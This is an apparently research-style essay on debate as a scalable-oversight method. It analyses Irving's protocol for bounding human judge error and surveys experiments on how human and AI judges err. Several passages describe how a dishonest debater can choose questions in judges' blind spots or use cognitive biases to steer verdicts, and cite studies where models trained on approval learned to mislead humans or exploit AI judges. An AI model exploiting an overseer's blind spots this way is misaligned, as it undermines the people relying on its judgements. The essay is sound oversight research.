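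These errors add to the human's own. If the human is already wrong on a mass of ε and Bob falsifies another ε, up to 2ε of the answers can differ from the correct ones. An honest Alice is certain to win only if her argument survives 2ε of wrong answers. The two-worlds argument shows that no protocol can avoid the factor of 2. If a true claim has a sensitive block made up of two parts, each with a mass of at most ε, the human may be wrong about the first part in a world where the claim is true, or wrong about the second part in a world where it is false. The human's answers are the same in both worlds, so no protocol can always get both right.

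This argument relies on unlimited computing power, because Bob has to know every mistake the human would make, and Alice has to know which arguments would survive every set Bob might mark. Irving points out that if the debaters are limited to small circuits, the game can take into account only sets of questions that have an efficient description. He thinks something meaningful would still be true, "but not with confidence". The limits hurt an honest Bob more than a dishonest one, because an honest Bob has to cover every mistake that Alice might exploit, and human mistakes may follow no simple rule. A dishonest Bob can do damage with a very simple classifier, such as "mark the question about the passport".

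### A frozen copy of Bob

Bob can't write his classifier down. If questions are 1,000 bits long, a complete list of marks would need 2^1000 entries. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination, where copies of a debater answer separately:

1. The debate starts with a claim.
2. The developer takes a snapshot of Bob at this point and calls the copy Cliff. Asked about any question, Cliff says whether to mark it. He starts again from the same snapshot each time, so he can't adjust his answers to earlier ones.
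3. The verifier draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't mark too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff marks.

Both debaters can consult Cliff before they commit to anything, so Alice can steer her argument away from the questions he marks.

The post doesn't give a sample size for the third step, but we can estimate one. Suppose ε is 0.1%, and the check should distinguish a Cliff who marks 0.1% of questions from one who marks 0.2%, with at most a 1% chance of error either way. With 33,000 samples, the first would mark about 33 questions and the second about 66, and disqualifying Bob at 48 or more keeps both error rates within the limit. In general, the check takes about 33/ε samples, or 33 million for an ε of one in a million. Only Cliff has to answer them, so they take no human time.

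A dishonest Bob could still mark somewhat more than his share without getting caught. In this example, Alice's argument should survive 0.3% of errors, with 0.2% from Cliff and 0.1% from the human. Catching a Cliff who exceeds the limit by only a tenth takes about 2.3 million samples instead of 33,000.

The developer could sample from μ without a formula for it by drawing from a large archive of real questions, as long as the archive represents μ and the developer freezes Cliff before drawing. If μ is the induced distribution, the draws would have to come from debates by the same trained agents.

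Irving sees a harder problem: Cliff has to know, before the debate begins, which possible questions the human would misjudge. It would be easier to build the classifier piece by piece as the debate goes down the tree, giving each branch part of the allowance. But different branches can ask the same question. If a study appears in three branches, Cliff must mark it in all of them or in none, and a fixed allowance for each branch doesn't ensure this. Irving leaves the problem open.

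### True claims that Alice can't defend

To stay sound, the protocol rejects some true claims. In the holiday debate, the outcome depended on whether a passport could arrive in time. A person can look this up and will almost certainly get it right. But this one question has a tiny probability under any broad μ, so Bob may mark it and reverse the answer. Alice then loses a debate she would have won under an ordinary protocol.

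More evidence helps only if it makes up more than a fraction ε of μ. The three-level tree of majority votes, with 66 of 99 sub-claims in favour of every true claim, has 970,299 leaves, and it takes 4,913 wrong answers to overturn. If μ is uniform over a billion questions and ε is 0.1%, Bob may mark a million questions, which is more than the number of leaves in the tree. The following figures show how small ε must be before an honest Alice is certain to win with this tree.

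| Questions covered by μ (all equally likely) | Smallest mass that reverses the verdict | ε must be below |
|---|---|---|
| The tree's own 970,299 leaves | 0.51% | 0.25% |
| 100 million, including the leaves | 0.0049% | 0.0025% |
| A billion, including the leaves | 0.00049% | 0.00025% |

Whether the argument looks robust or hopeless depends on how broad μ is. A narrow μ gives Alice a chance, but the third premise becomes a much stronger claim about people, because the human must be reliable on the particular questions this tree raises.

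The cryptographer Wei Dai made a similar objection in the comments on UK AISI's post. He replaced the human with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any program will ever stop. The debate is about whether one program, T, stops, and μ is uniform over all programs. If programs are 100 bits long and ε is one in a million, Bob can overrule about 10^24 answers. He needs to overrule only the answers that bear on T, a tiny fraction of all answers. Alice can then win only if she can prove the answer without the oracle.

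Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply didn't address it. The analogy seems right for any claim that depends on a narrow set of facts. Questions for people are more connected than questions about arbitrary programs, and a claim in medicine may draw on trials, animal studies and chemistry. Even so, few claims have supporting evidence in as many as one in a thousand of the questions that people normally receive, and the claim that a certain function in a program returns the right value surely doesn't.

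Some of this loss is unavoidable. By the argument with two worlds, no protocol that assumes only the third premise can reliably accept a true claim that has a sensitive block with a mass of at most ε. Suppose ε = 0.1% and a true claim depends on a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold. At least one step has a mass of at most 0.1%, so Alice cannot reliably get the claim accepted, whatever μ is.

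This reasoning covers the worst case for each claim. Dai asked whether Bob picks his classifier after seeing the claim, and in the version with Cliff he does. If he had to pick it beforehand, he would need to spread his allowance over every claim that might come up. Suppose each claim depends on a single question of its own, drawn from μ. With ε = 0.1%, a dishonest Bob could then block at most one true claim in a thousand, and the human's own mistakes would make Alice lose at most one more in a thousand. An honest Bob with unlimited computing power would lose nothing by choosing early, because the human's mistakes don't depend on the claim. A realistic Bob would have to anticipate human mistakes on every subject at once, which makes the problem with Cliff's foresight far worse. Bob could also still concentrate his marks if he could guess what the debates would be about.

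### Choosing ε

Dai also asked how anyone could measure a human error rate on questions with no known right answers. Irving's first suggestion was to compare judges with larger and more expert teams, but this also requires knowing μ, "which is hard".

Suppose such a team is always right. To show with 95% confidence that a judge's error rate is at most 0.1%, the team has to answer about 3,000 randomly drawn questions and find that the judge got every one right. For an error rate of one in a million, it has to answer about 3 million. In the table above, Alice needs an ε of 0.00025% when μ covers a billion questions, which would take about 1.2 million expert answers to confirm. If the team shares the judge's misconceptions, it will confirm the judge's wrong answers, so the measured error rate can be too low however many questions the team checks.

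Irving's second suggestion was to set ε by what is competitive rather than by what is known to be safe. A developer would choose some useful task, such as research on AI safety, raise ε until the protocol starts to hinder progress, then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", but expects that developers will have to set many safety parameters this way.

This procedure measures how much error useful arguments can tolerate, but people may make more mistakes than that. If arguments on the chosen task can tolerate an error rate of 0.01% and people are wrong about 0.1% of questions, the developer will settle on an ε of about 0.01%. An honest Bob then can't mark all the human's mistakes, and a dishonest Alice can use one he leaves unmarked. The developer couldn't detect this from the measurements, because the protocol would appear to be working well.

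UK AISI's sketch leaves open what level of systematic error is low enough. Part of its answer to errors in unknown places is to limit the damage they can do. Because nobody can say where human judgement fails, the sketch assumes every remaining error is as harmful as possible and restricts the system to settings where a small number of harmful actions can't cause a disaster. With an error rate of 0.1% and 10,000 actions, such a setting has to withstand about ten harmful actions, possibly coordinated. The sketch also confines the system to AI research, partly because it expects people to have fewer systematic biases there.

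### Later work on a fallible oracle

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues raised the question of an oracle with a limited set of errors. Irving's protocol partly answers it, but only for debaters with unlimited computing power and arguments with enough redundancy. Later theory has mostly taken other approaches, and the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 still needs a correct judge.

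Chen and colleagues allow some wrong answers, but they count them among the questions that the computation actually asks. The bound applies directly to those questions, which avoids the gap between natural and induced distributions. A low error rate on everyday questions is therefore no evidence that the bound holds.

Another possibility is to take the choice of questions away from the AI. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the human reviews a single model's claim by checking parts of it, and only randomly chosen parts count as evidence. One example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose a flawed schedule breaks at least 5% of its requirements, and the human misses at most one in ten of the breaches they check. About 100 random checks then reduce the chance of accepting a flawed schedule to 1%. False alarms also matter, because a single failed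 check leads to rejection. If the human wrongly sees a conflict in one check out of a thousand, a conflict-free schedule passes all 100 checks about 90% of the time.

The guarantee requires the error bounds to hold after every possible dialogue, which is a demanding condition. Random selection stops a dishonest model from choosing which questions the human answers, but the model still chooses where to put its errors. If it needs to break only 1% of the requirements, it could choose the 1% that the human always overlooks, and random checks would never expose it.

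In AISI's Alignment Project's open problem about an estimator that blocks questions exploiting human bias, a cap like Irving's cap on Cliff could stop a dishonest estimator from blocking everything. The cap would have to work for debaters with limited computing power, and it would run into the same difficulty with questions that appear in several branches. *Can we trust the judge*, a forum proposal, gives the estimator's job to a third model trained on data from psychology experiments. The model would score each sub-claim for its likely appeal to known biases, and the protocol would withhold high-scoring sub-claims or show them with a warning. *Can we trust the judge* notes that skill at predicting people's choices in psychology experiments may not carry over to spotting manipulation in open debate. The proposal is untested, and it targets biases that psychologists already know about, while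 the errors in Irving's third premise are in unknown places.

When verdicts serve as training feedback, even a few wrong ones can cause many more mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know in advance how the judge decides. In each round they receive a question, propose an answer, debate it and see only the verdict, not whether the answer was correct. For any constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes at least on the order of dk mistakes on these problems.

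With d = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts in 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes, so a 1% error rate in judging becomes roughly 10% in the answers, up to a constant factor. Wrong labels do much less damage when learning from ordinary labelled examples. When k labels are wrong, the number of mistakes beyond k grows only in proportion to √k, so in the long run the learner's error rate approaches that of the labels. Lechner and colleagues constructed their problems to be difficult, and typical tasks may be easier. But their result holds even if both debaters cooperate to find the right answer and neither looks for the judge's mistakes.

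## How human judges err, and which model fits them

Each model of error makes assumptions about how often judges are wrong, whether they repeat a mistake, whether other judges share it, and whether a debater can lead them to it. Most experiments with human judges measure only how often the judges are wrong. In a typical experiment, the judge reads a whole debate and picks one of two answers, which is a larger task than answering a leaf question.

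### How often people are wrong

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. In debates, two copies of a language model with access to the story argued for different answers and could support them with quotations that a computer verified. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge questioned it. The 21 judges were paid annotators, chosen from 30 for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. They were wrong in 161 of 953 judgements, with error rates of 12% in debates and 22% in consultancies. With no help, people were wrong 40% of the time.

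Khan and colleagues then went through all 161 mistakes and recorded the causes. A mistake could have several.

| Cause | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater chose poor evidence | 67% |
| The honest debater did not answer the opponent's points | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily show the right answer | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
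| The right answer was only implicit in the story | 14% |
| The debate was hard to follow | 9% |
| The judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 5% |
| The judge picked the wrong answer by accident | 4% |

Accidental choices therefore affected about 0.5% of all debate verdicts, and lapses of attention about 3%. Most of the other mistakes came from what the honest debater wrote or left out, so a second judge reading the same debate might well have made them too.

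Later experiments with less familiar or more contested material found higher error rates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 misjudged 30% of factual claims with the help of a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate reduced wrong answers from 59% to 42%, while about half of answers were wrong after consultancy. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people who judged debates about detective stories accused the wrong suspect about 48% of the time, although most of those debates contained deliberate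 manipulation.

These figures measure human error under different conditions, so they don't estimate a single error rate. Khan and colleagues selected good judges and gave them verified quotations, while Carro and colleagues made sure that many of their judges started out wrong. The difference also affects how far a protocol can rely on a judge's confidence. In the story debates without questions from the judge, discarding answers given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, even the most confident 28% of answers were wrong a quarter of the time.

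*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well experts can say what is wrong with a piece of reasoning, which is closer to what a leaf question requires. A clinician who checked complete answers to difficult medical questions identified the error in only 34% of the flawed ones. Experts did better on single sentences, identifying the error in 87% of flawed sentences about Lojban, a constructed language, and 85% of those about surgery (by a majority of three clinicians), but only 59% of those about law. When an argument reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reason, programmers found the flaw 26% of the time. Some of these failures may be disagreements about how to describe an error that everybody noticed.

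### Whether a judge repeats a mistake

An experimenter could test whether a mistake is persistent by asking the same person the same question again, after the person has forgotten the first answer and without giving them anything new to read in between. Khan and colleagues never asked a judge the same question twice, and Carro and colleagues repeated the question only after the judge had read a debate.

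Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people three chances at each question, with new information each time. Their 106 participants, freelancers based in the United Kingdom, answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. For each question they:

1. stated how confident they were in each option;
2. read an answer by an older GPT-4 model, which they knew was right most of the time but not always, and revised their confidence;
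3. researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final figure.

Half of them also received a list of research questions that the same model wrote to help them check its answer. The model answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

On the 12 questions the model got wrong, people became more confident in its answer after doing their own research. Their confidence rose more when the model was right, so the research had some value. But final accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it, and people could have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's answers.

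The participants' explanations suggest why. Many treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The lists didn't help much, because experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert to the right one. In a debate, an able critic would look for the contradiction and show it to the judge, so these results may overstate the problem for such debates. They are more worrying for UK AISI's idea of measuring human error by comparing judges with teams that have more time, because more time made these participants surer of their mistakes.

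Group discussion didn't correct many mistakes either. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% after groups talked about a debate for three to ten minutes.

A false belief can also cause mistakes on questions the judge has never seen, and Carro and colleagues designed their questions around this. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to misjudge both a question about American policy towards them in the 1970s and a question about an accident in 2000, even though the two questions differ in wording and subject.

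Courts offer some indirect evidence on consistency. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that rules with a few simple conditions left only 2% to 33% of each judge's cases unexplained. Rules fitted to one judge predicted other judges' decisions badly. Nobody knows the right answers in these cases, so the results don't measure error, but they suggest that a person's judgements can be regular enough for a debater to learn. A panel would help against such habits as long as its members have different ones.

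### Whether judges share their mistakes

The published scores in *Confirmation Bias* allow a rough estimate of how much people's mistakes overlapped. All participants answered the same 48 questions. If each had been wrong on 26% of them independently of the others, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points. If everyone had copied the model, the standard deviation would have been zero. The actual standard deviation in the group without research questions was 4 points, which implies an average correlation between two people's errors of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. By the formula for effective votes, nine such people are equivalent to 1.4 to 1.8 independent judges.

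In the group with research questions, the standard deviation was 6 points, which is compatible with little overlap but also with more, because differences in ability widen the spread. In a statistical model of both groups together, question difficulty varied about three times as much as people's ability, measured in log-odds, which suggests that the questions were the main source of variation.

Pooling worked better for the story debates. Khan and colleagues had four to eight judgements per question under each protocol. Combining them, with more weight on confident judges, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Six independent judges who are each wrong 12% of the time would reach 98.6% with a simple majority. The shortfall may mean that judges shared some mistakes, but it amounts to fewer than two of the test's 47 questions. Khan and colleagues also note that pooling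 may have made up for poor play by the honest debater in some debates, as well as for judges' mistakes.

Voting helped people less in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Groups that voted after a debate were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident members' votes counted for more. They did much better than when they voted before the debate, but individuals who had read a debate were already right about 61% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 67% of the time. The samples are too small to tell these figures apart with confidence. Still, one would expect only a modest gain when many members of a group start with the same false belief.

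### Whether debaters can steer judges

Liu and colleagues tested how much a debater can gain from presentation alone. In their debates about four detective stories, one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then had an AI model rewrite either the honest or the dishonest side's arguments to exploit one of four biases: fixing on whatever comes first, overlooking logical fallacies, being impressed by jargon, or preferring longer arguments. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

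The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when it had the manipulative arguments and 50% of the time when its opponent had them. The estimates for the separate biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually statistically significant.

A real opponent might reduce this effect by pointing out the fallacies and padding, which the other side couldn't do in the experiment because its text was fixed. Noticing the manipulation seems to help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But training could produce much stronger manipulation. The researchers used four well-known biases and screened the results on six AI models, without optimising anything against people.

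Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is weaker evidence that speaking order matters than it looks, because each story had the same speaking order in every version. The two figures therefore come from different pairs of stories, and the second pair may just have been harder.

More persuasive debaters can also make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues generated 16 drafts of each argument and kept the one that an AI model rated most convincing. With AI judges, this selection made debate verdicts more accurate, because the honest side gained more from it, but it made consultancy less accurate, because a consultant arguing for the wrong answer had no opponent. Human judges were also more accurate when the debaters were stronger models. Choosing the best of 16 drafts is only mild optimisation,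 so the result may not hold for debaters trained over many thousands of debates.

Evidence from outside debate suggests that training can steer models toward answers that humans misjudge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and found that people then accepted more of the models' wrong answers, although the models had not become better at the tasks. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after similar training, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The models in these experiments had no opponent, but the free-form debates at OpenAI in 2019 often went badly even with one.

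### AI models as stand-in judges

In UK AISI's safety case sketch, a model imitates the human judge in most debates, so the model's mistakes matter too. Many experiments also use AI judges, including those in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

When Khan and colleagues asked an AI judge each question three times and took the majority answer, its error rate fell only from about 21% to 17%, and more votes did not reduce it further. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about 11% with three votes and 2% with nine. Most of this judge's errors were therefore persistent, meaning that they recurred when it was asked the same question again.

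Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which an automated judge was confidently wrong. The combined verdict of three language models repeated the wrong answer in 82 of them, though agreement this close could also mean that some reference answers are wrong. In Carro and colleagues' AI experiments, which involved over 75,000 judgements, panels of seven models were no more accurate than panels of three.

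An AI judge may not make the same mistakes as the people it replaces. In the COVID-19 study, models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. Khan and colleagues found that human judges did about equally well with two weaker debaters that AI judges had ranked far apart. They concluded that people and models differ in what persuades them. A developer who tests an AI judge for blind spots could therefore miss those of human judges.

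Training against an AI judge shows how steering might develop. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward for solving mathematics problems. A single model trained this way learned to exploit the judge, earning higher rewards without a matching rise in correct answers. Training it in debates with an opponent reduced the problem, but the paper still predicts that debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. The timing of feedback may also matter. In *RLHS* (2025), feedback given before an answer's consequences were clear encouraged models to exploit the evaluator, and feedback based on simulated consequences reduced this. A debate judge usually has to decide before seeing any consequences.

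### How well each model fits

Independent random error fits accidental choices and lapses of attention, and it explains why pooling worked well for the story debates. It can't explain why some questions mislead most people who see them, or why 20 minutes of research made people more confident in wrong answers.

Assuming a fixed number of wrong answers is hard to justify at the error rates people have shown. A judge who is wrong 12% of the time has a 57% chance of making more than three mistakes in 33 answers. Three was a safe limit at a 1% error rate, but every rate in the debate experiments above is far higher.

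A fixed fraction looks safer at 12%, which is well below the limit of one third for a search. However, the 26% in *Confirmation Bias* is above the limit of one quarter for questions asked in one batch, and the 42% that Carro and colleagues found after debates is above both limits. These averages are also a poor guide to a single debate on a topic where the judge holds a false belief.

There is good evidence, though mostly indirect, that human errors are persistent. But the results on sorting without asking twice also assume that errors on different questions are independent, and a belief like the one about supersonic airliners makes them correlated.

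All of these findings are compatible with an error mass of some size, but they may not be compatible with a small one. The last section's examples used an ε of 0.1%, and people in these experiments were wrong at least a hundred times as often. Leaf questions should be easier to judge than whole debates, but they would have to be much easier for the error rate to fall to 0.1%.

Fully adversarial error is too pessimistic as a general description of human judges. The manipulation by Liu and colleagues changed a minority of verdicts, and people with false beliefs still moved towards the truth when they read a debate. The adversarial model may still be accurate for a few questions, where a debater knows of a false belief that the judge is certain about.

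### Random slips on top of shared mistakes

A mixture describes these results better than any single model. In this mixture, all judges misjudge a share b of the questions, and each judge independently errs on a share s of the rest. The following combinations of b and s all give an individual error rate of 12%, as in the story debates, but different error rates for a majority of five judges.

| Questions everybody misjudges (b) | Slips on the rest (s) | Majority of five wrong |
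|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 11.1% | 2.1% |
| 3% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| 12% | 0% | 12% |

Khan and colleagues' pooled error of 2% to 5% fits a b of about 1% to 5%. For the group without research questions in *Confirmation Bias*, the error rate and the spread of scores give a b of about 17% and an s of about 10%. These are rough fits to small samples, but people seem to have slipped about equally often in both experiments. Shared mistakes account for nearly all of the difference between the error rates of 12% and 26%.

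Five judges per question would remove most of the slips in either case, but the argument itself would have to tolerate the mistakes that judges share. For a three-level tree in which 66 of 99 sub-claims support each true claim, the sampling protocol is guaranteed to work only if the error mass is below 0.85%, so even a b of 1% would be slightly too high.

The mixture probably needs a third part. *UK AISI's Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs and systematic cognitive biases among the causes of human error. Limited attention mostly causes slips, which disappear when the same judge answers again. Asking again doesn't remove errors caused by an idiosyncratic belief, but a panel can outvote the judge who holds it. Neither method removes errors caused by a bias that most people share. A protocol that only repeats questions to one judge therefore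 leaves more errors than the table suggests.

The direction of errors matters too. Two judges can have the same error rate even though one overlooks flaws and the other sees flaws that aren't there. In a debate that ends at one leaf, overlooking flaws mainly endangers soundness and seeing nonexistent ones mainly completeness. *Can we trust the judge* proposes to model judges with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can distinguish true and false claims from how readily they say "true" in general.

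Good leaf questions would plausibly keep the shared part small. Two thirds of the wrong verdicts in the story debates involved poor evidence from the honest debater, and better debaters would choose better evidence. Experts did better on single sentences than on whole medical answers, at least in surgery and Lojban. In the detective debates, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive. This doesn't prove that the focus helped, since better judges may prefer physical evidence. If a debate about software ends with the question of which version of a library is running, a judge's bias would have little effect on the answer.

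The case is weaker for questions of interpretation. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Splitting such a task into smaller ones may only move the difficult part to a leaf. A judge with the wrong idea of what counts as deception will apply it to a single sentence just as they would to a whole report. Errors on factual leaves can probably be made close to random, but errors on interpretive leaves will probably remain largely shared.

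### Questions chosen by a strong debater

In all these debate experiments, researchers chose the questions. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters argued for assigned statements, so the results concern average cases rather than the worst claims a debater could reach. A dishonest debater in a recursive debate would look for the worst case. Even 953 correct judgements in a row would be compatible with an error rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a tree with a million leaves would contain about 3,000 misjudged questions for the debater to choose from.

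Experiments also need questions with known answers, whereas debate is meant for questions nobody can check directly, and people may be less reliable on those. But most of these judges were not experts and had to weigh several long arguments at once. A leaf question would be smaller, and a developer could ask a specialist to answer it.

A more informative experiment would run real recursive debates and give the same leaf questions to several people, and to some of them twice, several weeks apart. Half of the questions would come from random places in the debate tree. A debater trained to win would choose the other half, after practising on different judges. Changes between a person's two answers would reveal slips, and agreement on wrong answers would reveal shared mistakes. Comparing error rates between the two halves would show how many more errors judges make when a debater chooses the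 questions.

The two halves would need very different sample sizes. Confirming a very low error rate on the random questions would require checking thousands of answers. A few dozen of the chosen questions might be enough to expose a serious weakness, because a debater who has found a blind spot has a strong incentive to keep using it.
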